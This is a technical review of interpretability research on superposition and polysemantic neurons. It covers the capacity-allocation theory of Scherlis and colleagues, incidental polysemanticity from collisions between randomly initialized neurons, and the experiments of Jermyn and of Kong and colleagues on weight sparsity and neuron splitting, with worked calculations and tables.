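The same bound also gives some support to the opposite view. Adler and Shavit point out that it holds whether or not the network uses superposition. A network with one neuron per AND needs three weights for each output, and describing their positions takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits, which is within a constant factor of the minimum. For this family of tasks, sharing neurons can therefore make a network much narrower but can't shorten its description much.

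### What training finds

The main objection to these constructions is that training may not find them. Hänni and colleagues chose the readouts with full knowledge of the weights. They proved that a suitable network exists but did not show that gradient descent would find it. This gap matters because the dispute is about the networks that training produces under a weight limit.

Experiments with small networks have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues review a series of them. In the first, Braun and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the training target also contained a slight mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without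 it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on a version of the task without this mixing, using the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the other half.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network shared neurons again when they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily than the square does. The network then served all 100 features, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. This shared code used only about a tenth of the possible connections between features and neurons. To test the code, they copied the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. So training can produce a shared code that is also fairly sparse, but whether it does depends on the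 loss.

Evidence from the AND task is also divided. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the all-pairs task in a toy model with a trainable readout and reports dense circuits, unlike the sparse random wiring of Hänni and colleagues. But Adler and Shavit cite later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, who found that small networks trained in the ordinary way used the method of routing both inputs of an AND to a common set of neurons.

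To show that neurons share a computation, one has to change their activations and check whether the later computation changes in the predicted way, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did. Reading extra features from a layer with a probe isn't enough. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, even before training, so a probe could find such a feature in a weight-sparse model that never uses it.

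The experiments in that series varied the target and the loss but not the number of weights, so they didn't test the effect of a weight limit. The count of readout weights suggests that a limit works against sharing when neurons are plentiful. A limit could also move the sharing to parts of the network that it affects less, or leave single units with different functions in different contexts. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their sparse models are still often spread over units with other functions. This fits reduced sharing better than complete separation, though it doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

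## The view that sharing neurons is efficient

A layer with fewer neurons than useful features can leave some features out or let some of them share neurons. Sharing is often better, because representing a feature with some interference may still reduce the loss more than leaving it out. Scherlis and colleagues work out how a network should divide its capacity, which is limited to one dimension per neuron, to minimize its loss.

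### Spending a fixed capacity

Suppose one feature has 0.6 of a dimension and another has 0.4. If a little extra capacity would help the first feature more than losing it would hurt the second, moving it improves the network. At the optimum no such move remains, so a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for all features that share. The benefit may be higher for a feature with a full dimension, because it cannot take any more capacity, and lower for a feature with none, because it has no capacity to lose. Each feature therefore ends up with a full dimension, part of one, or none.

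The rule assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each way of dividing the total capacity among features can be achieved by some weight matrix. It doesn't guarantee that any features share dimensions. If each increase in a feature's capacity lowers the loss less than the one before, spreading capacity across features works better. If each increase lowers the loss more, the best allocation gives some features a full dimension and the rest nothing.

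To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that they could solve exactly. Its target is a single number, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results and a bias. A neuron with weights a and b on two features outputs

(ax₁ + bx₂)² = a²x₁² + b²x₂² + 2ab x₁x₂

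The first two terms are useful, but the product x₁x₂ is not in the target, so it is the price of sharing. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the bias is optimal, the expected squared error is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to the neurons, and k is the kurtosis of the features, which equals the average of x⁴ when the variance is 1. The first sum penalises differences between a feature's strength in the network and its importance, and the second penalises overlap between features.

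### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

For a feature with importance v and capacity C, whose weights have the best length for that capacity, a little more capacity reduces the loss at the rate

2 [ (k − 1)v / ((k − 3)C + 2) ]²

When k is above 3, the denominator grows with C, so returns diminish and features can share capacity. When k is below 3, the denominator shrinks as C grows, so returns increase and each feature gets either full capacity or none. When k is exactly 3, the rate is 2v² regardless of capacity.

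Let λ be the value of the expression in square brackets for the features that share. With k above 3, a feature gets its own dimension if v is at least λ, and the network drops it if (k − 1)v/2 is at most λ. In between, it gets

C = [ (k − 1)v/λ − 2 ] / (k − 3)

The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to the number of neurons.

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features easily exceed it. Suppose a feature is nonzero with probability p. To keep its variance at 1, its nonzero values must scale as 1/√p. Their fourth powers then scale as 1/p², but they occur only a fraction p of the time, so the kurtosis scales as 1/p. If the nonzero values are uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when the feature is present in fewer than 60% of inputs and reaches 180 when it is present in 1%.

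As features become rarer, leaving one out causes more error. The square of a rare feature is usually zero and occasionally very large, so a network that ignores the feature makes large errors. The error from a given overlap between features stays the same, because the product of two independent features has a variance of 1 however rare they are.

### Three features and two neurons

Take three features with importances 6, 3 and 2, each present in 20% of inputs, and a network with two neurons. The kurtosis is 9, so the formula for a feature that shares becomes C = (4v/λ − 1)/3. Suppose that the most important feature has a neuron of its own. The other two must then divide one dimension, which requires

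(4 × 3/λ − 1)/3 + (4 × 2/λ − 1)/3 = 1

This gives λ = 4 and capacities of 2/3 and 1/3. The assumption about the first feature holds because its importance, 6, is greater than λ. Extra capacity for either of the two features that share a dimension would reduce the loss at a rate of 32. The rate for the first feature is still 72 when it reaches a full dimension.

The squared weights of the two features that share a neuron are 8/3 and 4/3, below their importances of 3 and 2, which limits the interference. These shortfalls add 4.4 to the loss and the overlap adds 14.2, for a total of 18.7 after rounding. Giving the second feature its own neuron and dropping the third would give a loss of 8 × 2² = 32.

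The same calculation for other frequencies gives the following results. Because the model rescales features to variance 1, losses can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Inputs with each feature | Kurtosis | Best capacities | Lowest loss | Loss with one feature per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 1, 1, 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 9 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 18.7 | 32 |
| 2% | 90 | 1, 0.60, 0.40 | 23.4 | 356 |

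When every feature is always present, the network does best to drop the third one. Using the shared weights from the 20% case would raise the loss from 3.2 to 14.7. The network may also drop a sparse feature if it isn't important enough. In the 20% case, it drops the third feature once that feature's importance falls to 0.75, a quarter of the second feature's.

Rotating this model's activation vector leaves its output unchanged but, as in the earlier example of a rotated code, adds weights, typically giving six instead of three. A limit on weights would therefore favour the version whose neurons respond to fewer features, but features might still share neurons. With four equally important sparse features and two neurons, one optimal solution puts two features on each neuron and uses four weights. Another spreads all four features over both neurons and uses eight weights. Both have the same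 loss, because the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the capacities. In this case, a weight limit could make each neuron respond to fewer features while leaving every feature with half a dimension.

### How much sharing gains in other models

The advantage of sharing can be much larger than in the three-feature example. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner compared overlapping and non-overlapping directions in an autoencoder with d hidden dimensions and equally important features. The best overlapping directions remove d² times as much error as non-overlapping ones, up to a constant factor, when the output function cubes its input, there are more than d³ features, and each feature is present in fewer than about one in d³ inputs. Overlapping directions have no such advantage when the output is linear.

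A network may not represent every feature well, even when all are equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on an average input. Narrow networks represented some features well and almost ignored the rest, though they still represented more features than they had dimensions. Wider networks represented all 10,000. The width needed to represent every feature grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. In the quadratic model, by contrast, equally important and equally frequent sparse features get equal shares of capacity.

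A network of this kind with 1,000 dimensions and no overlap would have to ignore 9,000 features. Guo and colleagues derive formulas for very large networks, under which the shared code has roughly a seventh of that network's error. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first. So if separation does force a network to drop features, it will most likely drop the rare ones, and a test on common tasks could easily miss the loss.

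### Polysemantic neurons when only one can fire

When features share neurons in superposition, telling them apart takes several neurons or several levels of one neuron's activity. A neuron may respond to several features even without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at Anthropic to remove superposition by making activations sparse during training. The most extreme version allowed only one active neuron at a time, which eliminated superposition but left individual neurons polysemantic.

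They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present in each input. Each feature determines a different next token. The network outputs one set of probabilities when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave the correct token. If it always gave each token a probability of 1/4, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

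- If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty when it fires and divides the probability among the other three when it doesn't. The loss is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on A and B, the network always has two equally likely tokens left. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The neuron that mixes A and B gives the lower loss, although the network can no longer tell them apart. In this example, cross-entropy is lower when the neuron's on-off state carries more information, and it carries the most when the neuron fires half the time. If A alone made up half of the inputs, a neuron that fired only on A would therefore be the best choice.

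The gap grows in larger layers. Suppose 100 neurons, exactly one of which fires at a time, handle 1,000 such features. With ten features per neuron, the loss is ln 10, or 2.3. Giving 99 features their own neurons and leaving the last neuron for the other 901 gives a loss of 6.1, not much better than the 6.9 from guessing.

Bricken and colleagues caution that squared error may behave differently from cross-entropy. In their four-feature example, both neurons have a loss of exactly ½ if the loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. But language models train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

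That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Three neurons can bring the loss to zero without any mixing if one fires on A, one on B and one on C, and none fire on D. Korznikov and colleagues also found that limiting the number of active neurons made them much more predictable than neurons in a dense model, though not perfectly so.

The example also assumes that neurons are limited but connections are not. If each feature has its own input unit, the neuron for A and B needs two input weights and two output weights. The same four weights would support two neurons, one for A and one for B, and the only features the network could not distinguish would then be C and D. Its loss would be ½ × ln 2, or 0.35, half that of the mixed neuron. Separate neurons can therefore give a lower cross-entropy when weights are limited instead.

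### What separation should cost

The budget argument predicts that if the limit on weights forces one feature per unit, a network of fixed width must drop its less important features. Its neurons may then look cleaner partly because it represents fewer features. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights at a fixed total size made their models more interpretable but less capable. Their finding doesn't show that dropped features caused the loss of capability, because removing weights also limits what a network can compute with the features it keeps.

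Clean neurons can therefore be misleading. The small network described earlier that ignores half of its 100 features has less neuron sharing than the one trained on the fourth power of the error, which handles them all. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a solution computing only half of the features had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of the network that handles them all. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

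If features separate as networks widen, with no drop in performance, that would count against the prediction that cleaner networks represent less. This can happen in the three-feature example, where adding a third neuron lets the same three weights represent every feature separately and reduces the loss to zero. Such evidence would not count against the budget rule, under which extra neurons should reduce the pressure to share.

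Some trained networks have more monosemantic neurons than others without having a higher loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most monosemantic network, 503 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. When the task was to compute absolute values instead, networks with more monosemantic neurons had a lower loss.

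These networks had twice as many neurons as features, and their first layers were dense. When Jermyn and colleagues tried a simple form of sparsity to reduce the compute the extra neurons needed, the loss rose considerably. Studies that combine extra width with few weights are therefore more relevant. Kong and colleagues found that splitting neurons while keeping the number of weights fixed reduced interference and improved accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and more interpretable.

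### How far the budget argument reaches

The exact results of Scherlis and colleagues assume that features are independent. If two features never occur together, like heads and tails in the earlier example, the unwanted product x₁x₂ is always zero and sharing a neuron does no harm. If two rare features always occur together, the variance of their product grows as 1/p, in step with the kurtosis, so rarity no longer makes sharing more worthwhile. Real features are often related in one of these ways, so the best allocation depends on which features occur together as well as on how rare and important they are.

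The threshold of 3 is specific to this combination of squared neurons, a single output and squared error. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulations with ReLU and GELU neurons (the GELU is a smoother version of the ReLU), where common features each got a full dimension or none, and sparse features shared dimensions. But when they trained Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder with six features and three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

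The calculation also describes the best possible network, and Shi and colleagues point out that training may not reach it. Even when training reaches a low loss, the loss may not determine how features are arranged. Jermyn and colleagues' networks reached equal losses with either mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. A polysemantic neuron in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that sharing was efficient there.

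## Whether polysemantic neurons come from a shortage of neurons

The case for wide, sparse layers depends on the idea that features share neurons because there are too few neurons. In the compression experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, a shortage of neurons did cause features to mix, although the narrow layer still reproduced the original's output with a normalized error of about 8%. But the neurons in their wide dense model were still hard to describe, so a shortage may not be the only cause.

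*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues) showed that features can also end up on the same neuron by accident, even when there are enough neurons for all of them, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights connect two unrelated features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections. If this is common, making a network sparser could leave these shared neurons in place, and the pressure towards sparsity could even create them.

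### How one neuron wins a feature

A preliminary report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, studies a variant of Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder. The variant has n features and m hidden neurons, where m ≥ n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. The network has no biases and applies a ReLU only to its output, so the hidden activations can be negative.

The training loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The penalty therefore applies to activations, not weights. But when feature i is the only one present, the activations are exactly its weights wᵢ, so in this model penalizing the activations is the same as penalizing the weights. That would no longer hold if several features were present at once. The full loss is

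Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

where wᵢₖ is the weight from feature i to neuron k. The part with |wᵢ|² pushes every feature direction towards length 1, and the part with wᵢ · wⱼ discourages positive overlaps. When there are at least as many neurons as features, the overlaps matter little early in training, so each feature's weights at first develop almost independently of the others.

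Growth towards length 1 is proportional to the size of a weight, whereas the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate. Leaving out a constant factor, the size of a weight changes at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²) |wᵢₖ| − λ

Weights above λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. If λ is small, the length of wᵢ settles just below 1, where growth and shrinkage balance. The threshold is then about 1 divided by the sum of the feature's absolute weights. For example, if a feature uses two neurons with weights 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is 1.4 and the threshold is about 0.71, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks to zero.

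With many neurons, the threshold rises as weights disappear, until one neuron is left, usually the one that started with the largest weight. According to the report's analysis, this takes a training time on the order of 1/λ. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, so the L1 penalty isn't necessary for it.

### Counting the collisions

Two features collide if they start with their largest weight on the same neuron. By symmetry, this happens with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

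n(n − 1) / 2m

For 100 features and 100 neurons this is 49.5, and with 1,000 neurons it is still about 5.

Whether colliding features stay together depends on the signs of their weights. If the weights have the same sign, the features overlap positively, and the loss pushes the weights toward zero until at least one feature leaves the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes its effect, so nothing separates the features. Half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives an estimate of n(n − 1)/4m polysemantic neurons, or about 25 in the example. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, in which the counts roughly followed n²/4m. That formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest layer and 4 for the widest.

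This agreement needs explaining, because the estimate counts pairs of features, not neurons. A neuron favoured by two features with positive weights and two with negative weights accounts for four opposite-sign pairs. Only about 15 of the 100 neurons would start out favoured by at least one feature with a positive weight and at least one with a negative weight.

The difference probably comes from features that lose a same-sign collision and move to another neuron. Each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so 100 neurons offer 200 places. If the 100 features end up in different places at random, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

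100 × (100 × 99) / (200 × 199) ≈ 24.9

The expected number of neurons with neither place filled is the same. About 25 neurons would carry two features each and another 25 would carry none, so there would be no shortage of neurons.

For n features, bringing the expected number of polysemantic neurons below one takes about n²/4 neurons, or 2,500 for 100 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of sparse autoencoders, proves that with at least n² neurons, each feature is very likely to have its own neuron that starts out focused on it alone. The proof doesn't rule out that narrower layers could also work.

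Widening a network therefore reduces polysemanticity whether the cause is a shortage of neurons or an accident, so finding fewer polysemantic neurons in wider networks is not enough to identify the cause. A shortage ends once there is a neuron for every feature, whereas doubling the width only halves the number of accidents.

Removing connections at random doesn't change the collision estimate. If each feature connects to a random tenth of the neurons, its largest starting weight is still equally likely to be on any neuron, so two features collide with probability 1/m for m neurons. Connecting 100 features to all of 100 neurons takes 10,000 weights and gives 49.5 expected collisions, while connecting each feature to a random tenth of 1,000 neurons takes the same number of weights and gives 4.95. On this account, weight sparsity prevents collisions only by allowing a wider layer with the same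 number of weights.

### When features occur together

Sharing a neuron does no harm in this model because two features are never present together. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features occurred independently. The reply was that most unrelated features seldom occur together, so the competition between neurons should usually matter more, but that the effect of co-occurrence still needed to be measured.

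A small calculation suggests that training can get stuck with two features sharing a neuron even when separate neurons would give a lower loss. Suppose the features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, and a second neuron is unused. When both features are present, which happens occasionally, they cancel and the network loses both. Giving the second neuron small weights from the two features reduces the error only in proportion to the square of those weights, because the network uses each weight twice, once to store the feature and once to read it. The penalty on the weights rises in proportion to the weights themselves, so if they are small enough, it outweighs the benefit and pushes them back to zero. Ivanov and colleagues similarly describe incidental polysemanticity as a possible stable outcome of training that the network doesn't need in order to perform well.

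The model's other special property is that its neurons can be negative, like residual channels but unlike ReLU neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features could still share a ReLU neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

### Changing the solution that training reaches

If some mixing is an accident of training, changing how training starts should reduce it without making the network worse. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with their networks that recover 512 features from 64 numbers, using inputs that contained eight features on average. They presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic only if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

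They noticed that monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which stop weak interference from activating them, while polysemantic neurons had positive biases. So they started all the biases near −1. At first no neuron was active and the network couldn't learn, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned off the decay for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final solution.

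With 1,024 neurons, this produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, including low rates that had previously given mostly polysemantic ones. The loss was about the same. Jermyn and colleagues then varied the number of neurons and compared the negative start with an ordinary one:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with negative starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
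| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

Making neurons more monosemantic thus hurt performance slightly in layers with somewhat too few neurons, and improved it once there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for a shortage of neurons. Their results also show that it can occur without a shortage, since ordinary initialization left wide networks more polysemantic and with a higher loss.

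Some neurons in these networks were polysemantic for a reason other than shortage or chance. Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of 65 polysemantic neurons. The collision formula happens to predict 64 for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, but it doesn't depend on how many numbers the features are compressed into. When Jermyn and colleagues compressed them into 32 or 128 numbers instead of 64, the group changed to 33 or 130 neurons. These neurons responded to most features. Together they computed a roughly linear function that slightly raised each output in proportion to its input, which helped the network account for the chance that a faint feature was really present.

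The number of features present at once also mattered. When an average input contained about 128 of the 512 features, almost no monosemantic neurons remained, although there were still two neurons per feature. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to the input being compressed to 64 numbers, which are too few to recover that many active features exactly. Adding neurons would not supply the missing information.

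At its best setting, an L1 penalty on activations gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the negative biases did, with a somewhat higher loss on the task. A weaker penalty left more polysemantic neurons. So the kind of penalty that leads to shared neurons in the autoencoder reduced sharing in these networks. One likely reason is that these networks used ReLU neurons, which makes it harder for features to share a neuron by using opposite signs. Another is that several features were usually present together, so sharing caused more errors.

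Even a modest limit on weights raised the loss in these networks, but Jermyn and colleagues chose the connections at random before training and kept them fixed, so the result is evidence about how much fixed random connections raise the loss. These networks are also a hard case for sparse weights because each feature is spread over all 64 inputs. When a neuron adds up evidence for a feature, the signal grows in proportion to the number of inputs it reads, while random interference grows with the square root of that number. Reading 16 inputs instead of 64 therefore roughly doubles the interference relative to the signal. Jermyn and colleagues do not report whether the fixed connections made neurons more or less monosemantic.

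### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues select their transformers' connections during training by keeping the weights that are largest in magnitude after each update. This rule may also favour connections that become large early. Suppose feature A has weights of 0.8 and 0.6 to two neurons, and feature B has weights of −0.7 and 0.5 to the same neurons. If the network can keep only two weights, the rule keeps 0.8 and −0.7. Both features then use the first neuron and the second has no connections, although two weights would have been enough to give each feature its own neuron.

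The rule also makes the choice hard to reverse, because a weight that has just been set to zero goes back to zero unless it overtakes the smallest surviving weight in a single update. An L1 penalty shrinks all weights instead, but it also puts small weights at a disadvantage. These transformers also have sparser residual stream activations, which the autoencoder's penalty favors. Weight sparsity could therefore preserve some accidental sharing, most plausibly in residual channels.

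This is inferred from small models and has not been observed in weight-sparse transformers, and there are reasons to doubt it. The network starts dense and the limit tightens gradually, so the surviving weights reflect what it has learned as well as its random start. Dense training may separate the features before the limit takes effect, or it may mix them in a way that is hard to undo. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believed that no path of equal loss connected their mostly monosemantic and mostly polysemantic solutions, which would make it hard for training to move from one to the other later.

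Training the same network from different random starts would directly test whether features share neurons by accident. If they do, the pairs that share should change from run to run, whereas similar pairs should recur if features share because they rarely occur together or matter little. A second test would vary the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width, since the collision estimate predicts that random sparsity has no benefit without extra neurons.

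It may also be possible to separate the features after training. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a neuron that two features share and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which keeps the output the same. After a little noise is added to their incoming weights, further training might make each copy specialize in one feature. Adding a neuron would also relieve a shortage, so separating the features this way wouldn't show whether a shortage had caused them to share. But if the copy replaced an unused neuron and the features separated, the layer must already have had room for both. In a weight-sparse network, the copy would also need its own connections, unless the two neurons divided the original inputs between them, as they do in Fixed Parameter Expansion.

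## Tests that spread a fixed number of weights over more neurons

Kong and colleagues use Fixed Parameter Expansion to test whether a network mixes fewer features when the same number of weights connects more neurons. They first train a dense network with one hidden layer for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), which brings it close to its final accuracy. They then split each hidden neuron into α copies that share no inputs. Each copy keeps the original bias and output weights. They train both the split network and the original dense network for another 25 epochs to compare them.

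On the Boolean task, little pruning is needed to offset the extra output weights. A network with 32 inputs, eight neurons and one output loses 8 of 272 weights when α is 2. With 512 inputs, 100 output classes and α = 4, a third of the weights must be pruned, so some of the tests combine splitting with a good deal of ordinary pruning.

The split can also change what the network computes. The earlier detector for a clause of four literals has weights of 1 and a bias of −3. If a random split gives two literals to each copy, neither copy can fire, because its inputs add up to 2 at most. Further training then has to restore the detector. If the split keeps the clause together, one copy still detects it without further training.

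### Eight neurons and eight clauses

In the Boolean data, half of the inputs satisfy the formula, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Half of the inputs that don't satisfy it are near misses, in which some clause is one literal short of being satisfied.

Kong and colleagues' main example has eight neurons, eight clauses and α = 2. They trained this network for 1,000 epochs before the split and 1,000 after, much longer than their other networks, to make the patterns in the weights easier to see. The dense network reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 88.7% after random splitting and 99.4% after splitting by clause.

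The dense network formed clear detectors for only four of the eight clauses. A network that recognised four clauses with no false positives would identify half of the satisfying inputs and score about 75%, close to the measured figure. By the same calculation, the randomly split network's 88.7% corresponds to about six clauses. According to the coverage calculation, a random split leaves only four or five clauses with a sub-neuron that could detect them alone, so this network probably used several sub-neurons together to detect some clauses. Its weights are consistent with this, since the patterns for single clauses are more broken up between neurons.

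Kong and colleagues' dense network has enough neurons to give each of the eight clauses its own. In their data, a true literal is a number between 3 and 3.5 and a false one is between 0 and 0.5. A neuron with weights of 1 therefore receives at least 12 from a complete clause and at most 11 from an incomplete one, and a bias of −11 separates the two perfectly. The dense network didn't find this solution in 2,000 epochs of training, so in this example splitting made a good solution easier to find. That is compatible with Kong and colleagues' conclusion that neurons that share features hold the dense network back, but it looks more like accidental sharing than superposition forced by a shortage of neurons.

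### More clauses and more neurons

For the wider sweeps, Kong and colleagues went back to 25 epochs before and after the split and tried α = 2 and α = 4. With eight clauses, the relative gain in accuracy shrank as they added neurons. With eight neurons, the gain grew as they added clauses, then levelled off beyond about 16 clauses, which is where clauses begin to outnumber the 16 sub-neurons for α = 2. For α = 4 there are 32 sub-neurons, so clauses should outnumber them only at a higher clause count. The gains persisted when clauses and neurons increased together. Splitting by clause did best throughout, and random splitting brought modest gains in many configurations.

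The advantage of knowing the clauses mostly disappeared when they put a trainable linear layer in front of the network, so that the inputs to the neurons no longer had to correspond to single literals. With eight neurons and 32 clauses, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 83.7% with an informed split and to 84.0% with a random one. Splitting also helped when neurons were plentiful, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the gains in this setup either. With 32 neurons for eight clauses, a random split raised accuracy from 91.6% to 94.4%.

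### Measures that improve by construction

Kong and colleagues support the accuracy results with two measures of interference. Splitting lowers the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors (0 for orthogonal vectors, 1 for vectors that point the same way) and raises the total feature capacity. Both measures would improve somewhat regardless of what the neurons had learned.

Sub-neurons made from the same neuron share no inputs, so their similarity is exactly zero, but they can still be polysemantic. If one mixes clauses 1 to 4 and the other mixes clauses 5 to 8, their weight vectors are orthogonal and each responds to four unrelated things. Sub-neurons made from different neurons also share fewer inputs than the original neurons did. If the weights are of similar size, randomly splitting each neuron in two cuts the average similarity of these pairs by half before any further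 training. In the networks with eight clauses, the measured average fell from 0.29 to 0.17 after random splitting and to 0.15 after splitting by clause. Neither drop is larger than the split alone would produce.

Total capacity has a similar problem, because its ceiling, the number of dimensions, rises with width. Shi and colleagues give the tighter limit of the rank of the weight matrix, which also can't exceed the number of features. It is possible to estimate what the extra width does on its own. If n features point in random directions in D dimensions, the squared overlap between any two averages 1/D, and the total capacity is about

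nD / (D + n − 1)

The table shows this estimate next to the totals that Kong and colleagues measured. The dense networks had eight neurons. The split networks must have had 32, since 16 neurons could not give a total of 16.9.

| Clauses | Dense, measured | Random directions, D = 8 | Split by clause, measured | Split at random, measured | Random directions, D = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
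| 8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 25 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 16.3 |

The measured totals are close to those for random directions in nearly every row. The features overlap less in the wider layer, but random directions would too.

Kong and colleagues also found that accuracy and capacity improve together as the number of neurons increases, with the largest gains in the narrowest networks. Capacity would follow that pattern even if features pointed in random directions. For eight such features, going from 8 to 32 dimensions raises total capacity by 54%, while going from 32 to 128 raises it by only 16%. Accuracy gains can shrink over the same range for many reasons, so I would not read much into the correlation.

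Comparing the networks with the true clauses is more informative. For every pair of literals, Kong and colleagues took the dot product of the literals' weights to the hidden layer. They then grouped the literals with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the groups with the formula's clauses. In every configuration they tried, the groups matched the clauses better in networks split by clause than in dense ones. They also traced which connections contribute when a given clause is satisfied. Fewer connections generally contributed to two or more clauses in the networks split by clause, although the difference was small in some configurations. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

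Even clause recovery is partly a result of the split itself, which used the clauses. With eight clauses and α = 2, splitting by clause leaves the dot products within a clause unchanged and reduces those between clauses to 3/7 of their former size on average, before any further training. Random splitting doesn't have this effect, and in the main example it produced weaker clause structure. Accuracy is the only measure that neither kind of split improves automatically, but a gain in accuracy isn't enough to identify what caused it.

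### Image classifiers

The true features of an image are unknown, so Kong and colleagues grouped the inputs by clustering the trained weights and compared this with splitting the inputs at random. Most of their image tests used embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. The next table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The last column is for dense networks with twice as many neurons, and so twice as many weights.

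| Original neurons | Dense | Split by clusters | Split at random | Dense, twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Random splits did as well as informed ones, and the gains almost vanished in wider networks. The same happened on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and on 100 classes from ImageNet, a photo collection. Random splitting never added more than 1.3 percentage points of accuracy to a five-layer network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The reduction in weights is moderate, since a network split four ways on CIFAR-100 matched dense networks with about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

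The benefit of splitting seems to depend on the number of neurons relative to the difficulty of the task. With ten neurons, a random split added 0.8 points when the network had to distinguish 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes and 5.9 points with all 100. This fits the prediction that splitting helps most when many features have to share few neurons, though the number of classes is only a stand-in for the number of features.

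Some of the largest gains come from rescuing failed training and have little to do with interference between features. Kong and colleagues trained an image-processing network together with the classifier, using an embedding of 512 numbers and eight hidden neurons. The dense version scored 1.0%, which is chance for 100 classes, so it had learned nothing. Splitting by clusters raised the score to 42.3%, and splitting at random raised it to 14.9%. With 128 neurons, the dense network scored 59.7% and the split ones scored 59.8% to 59.9%.

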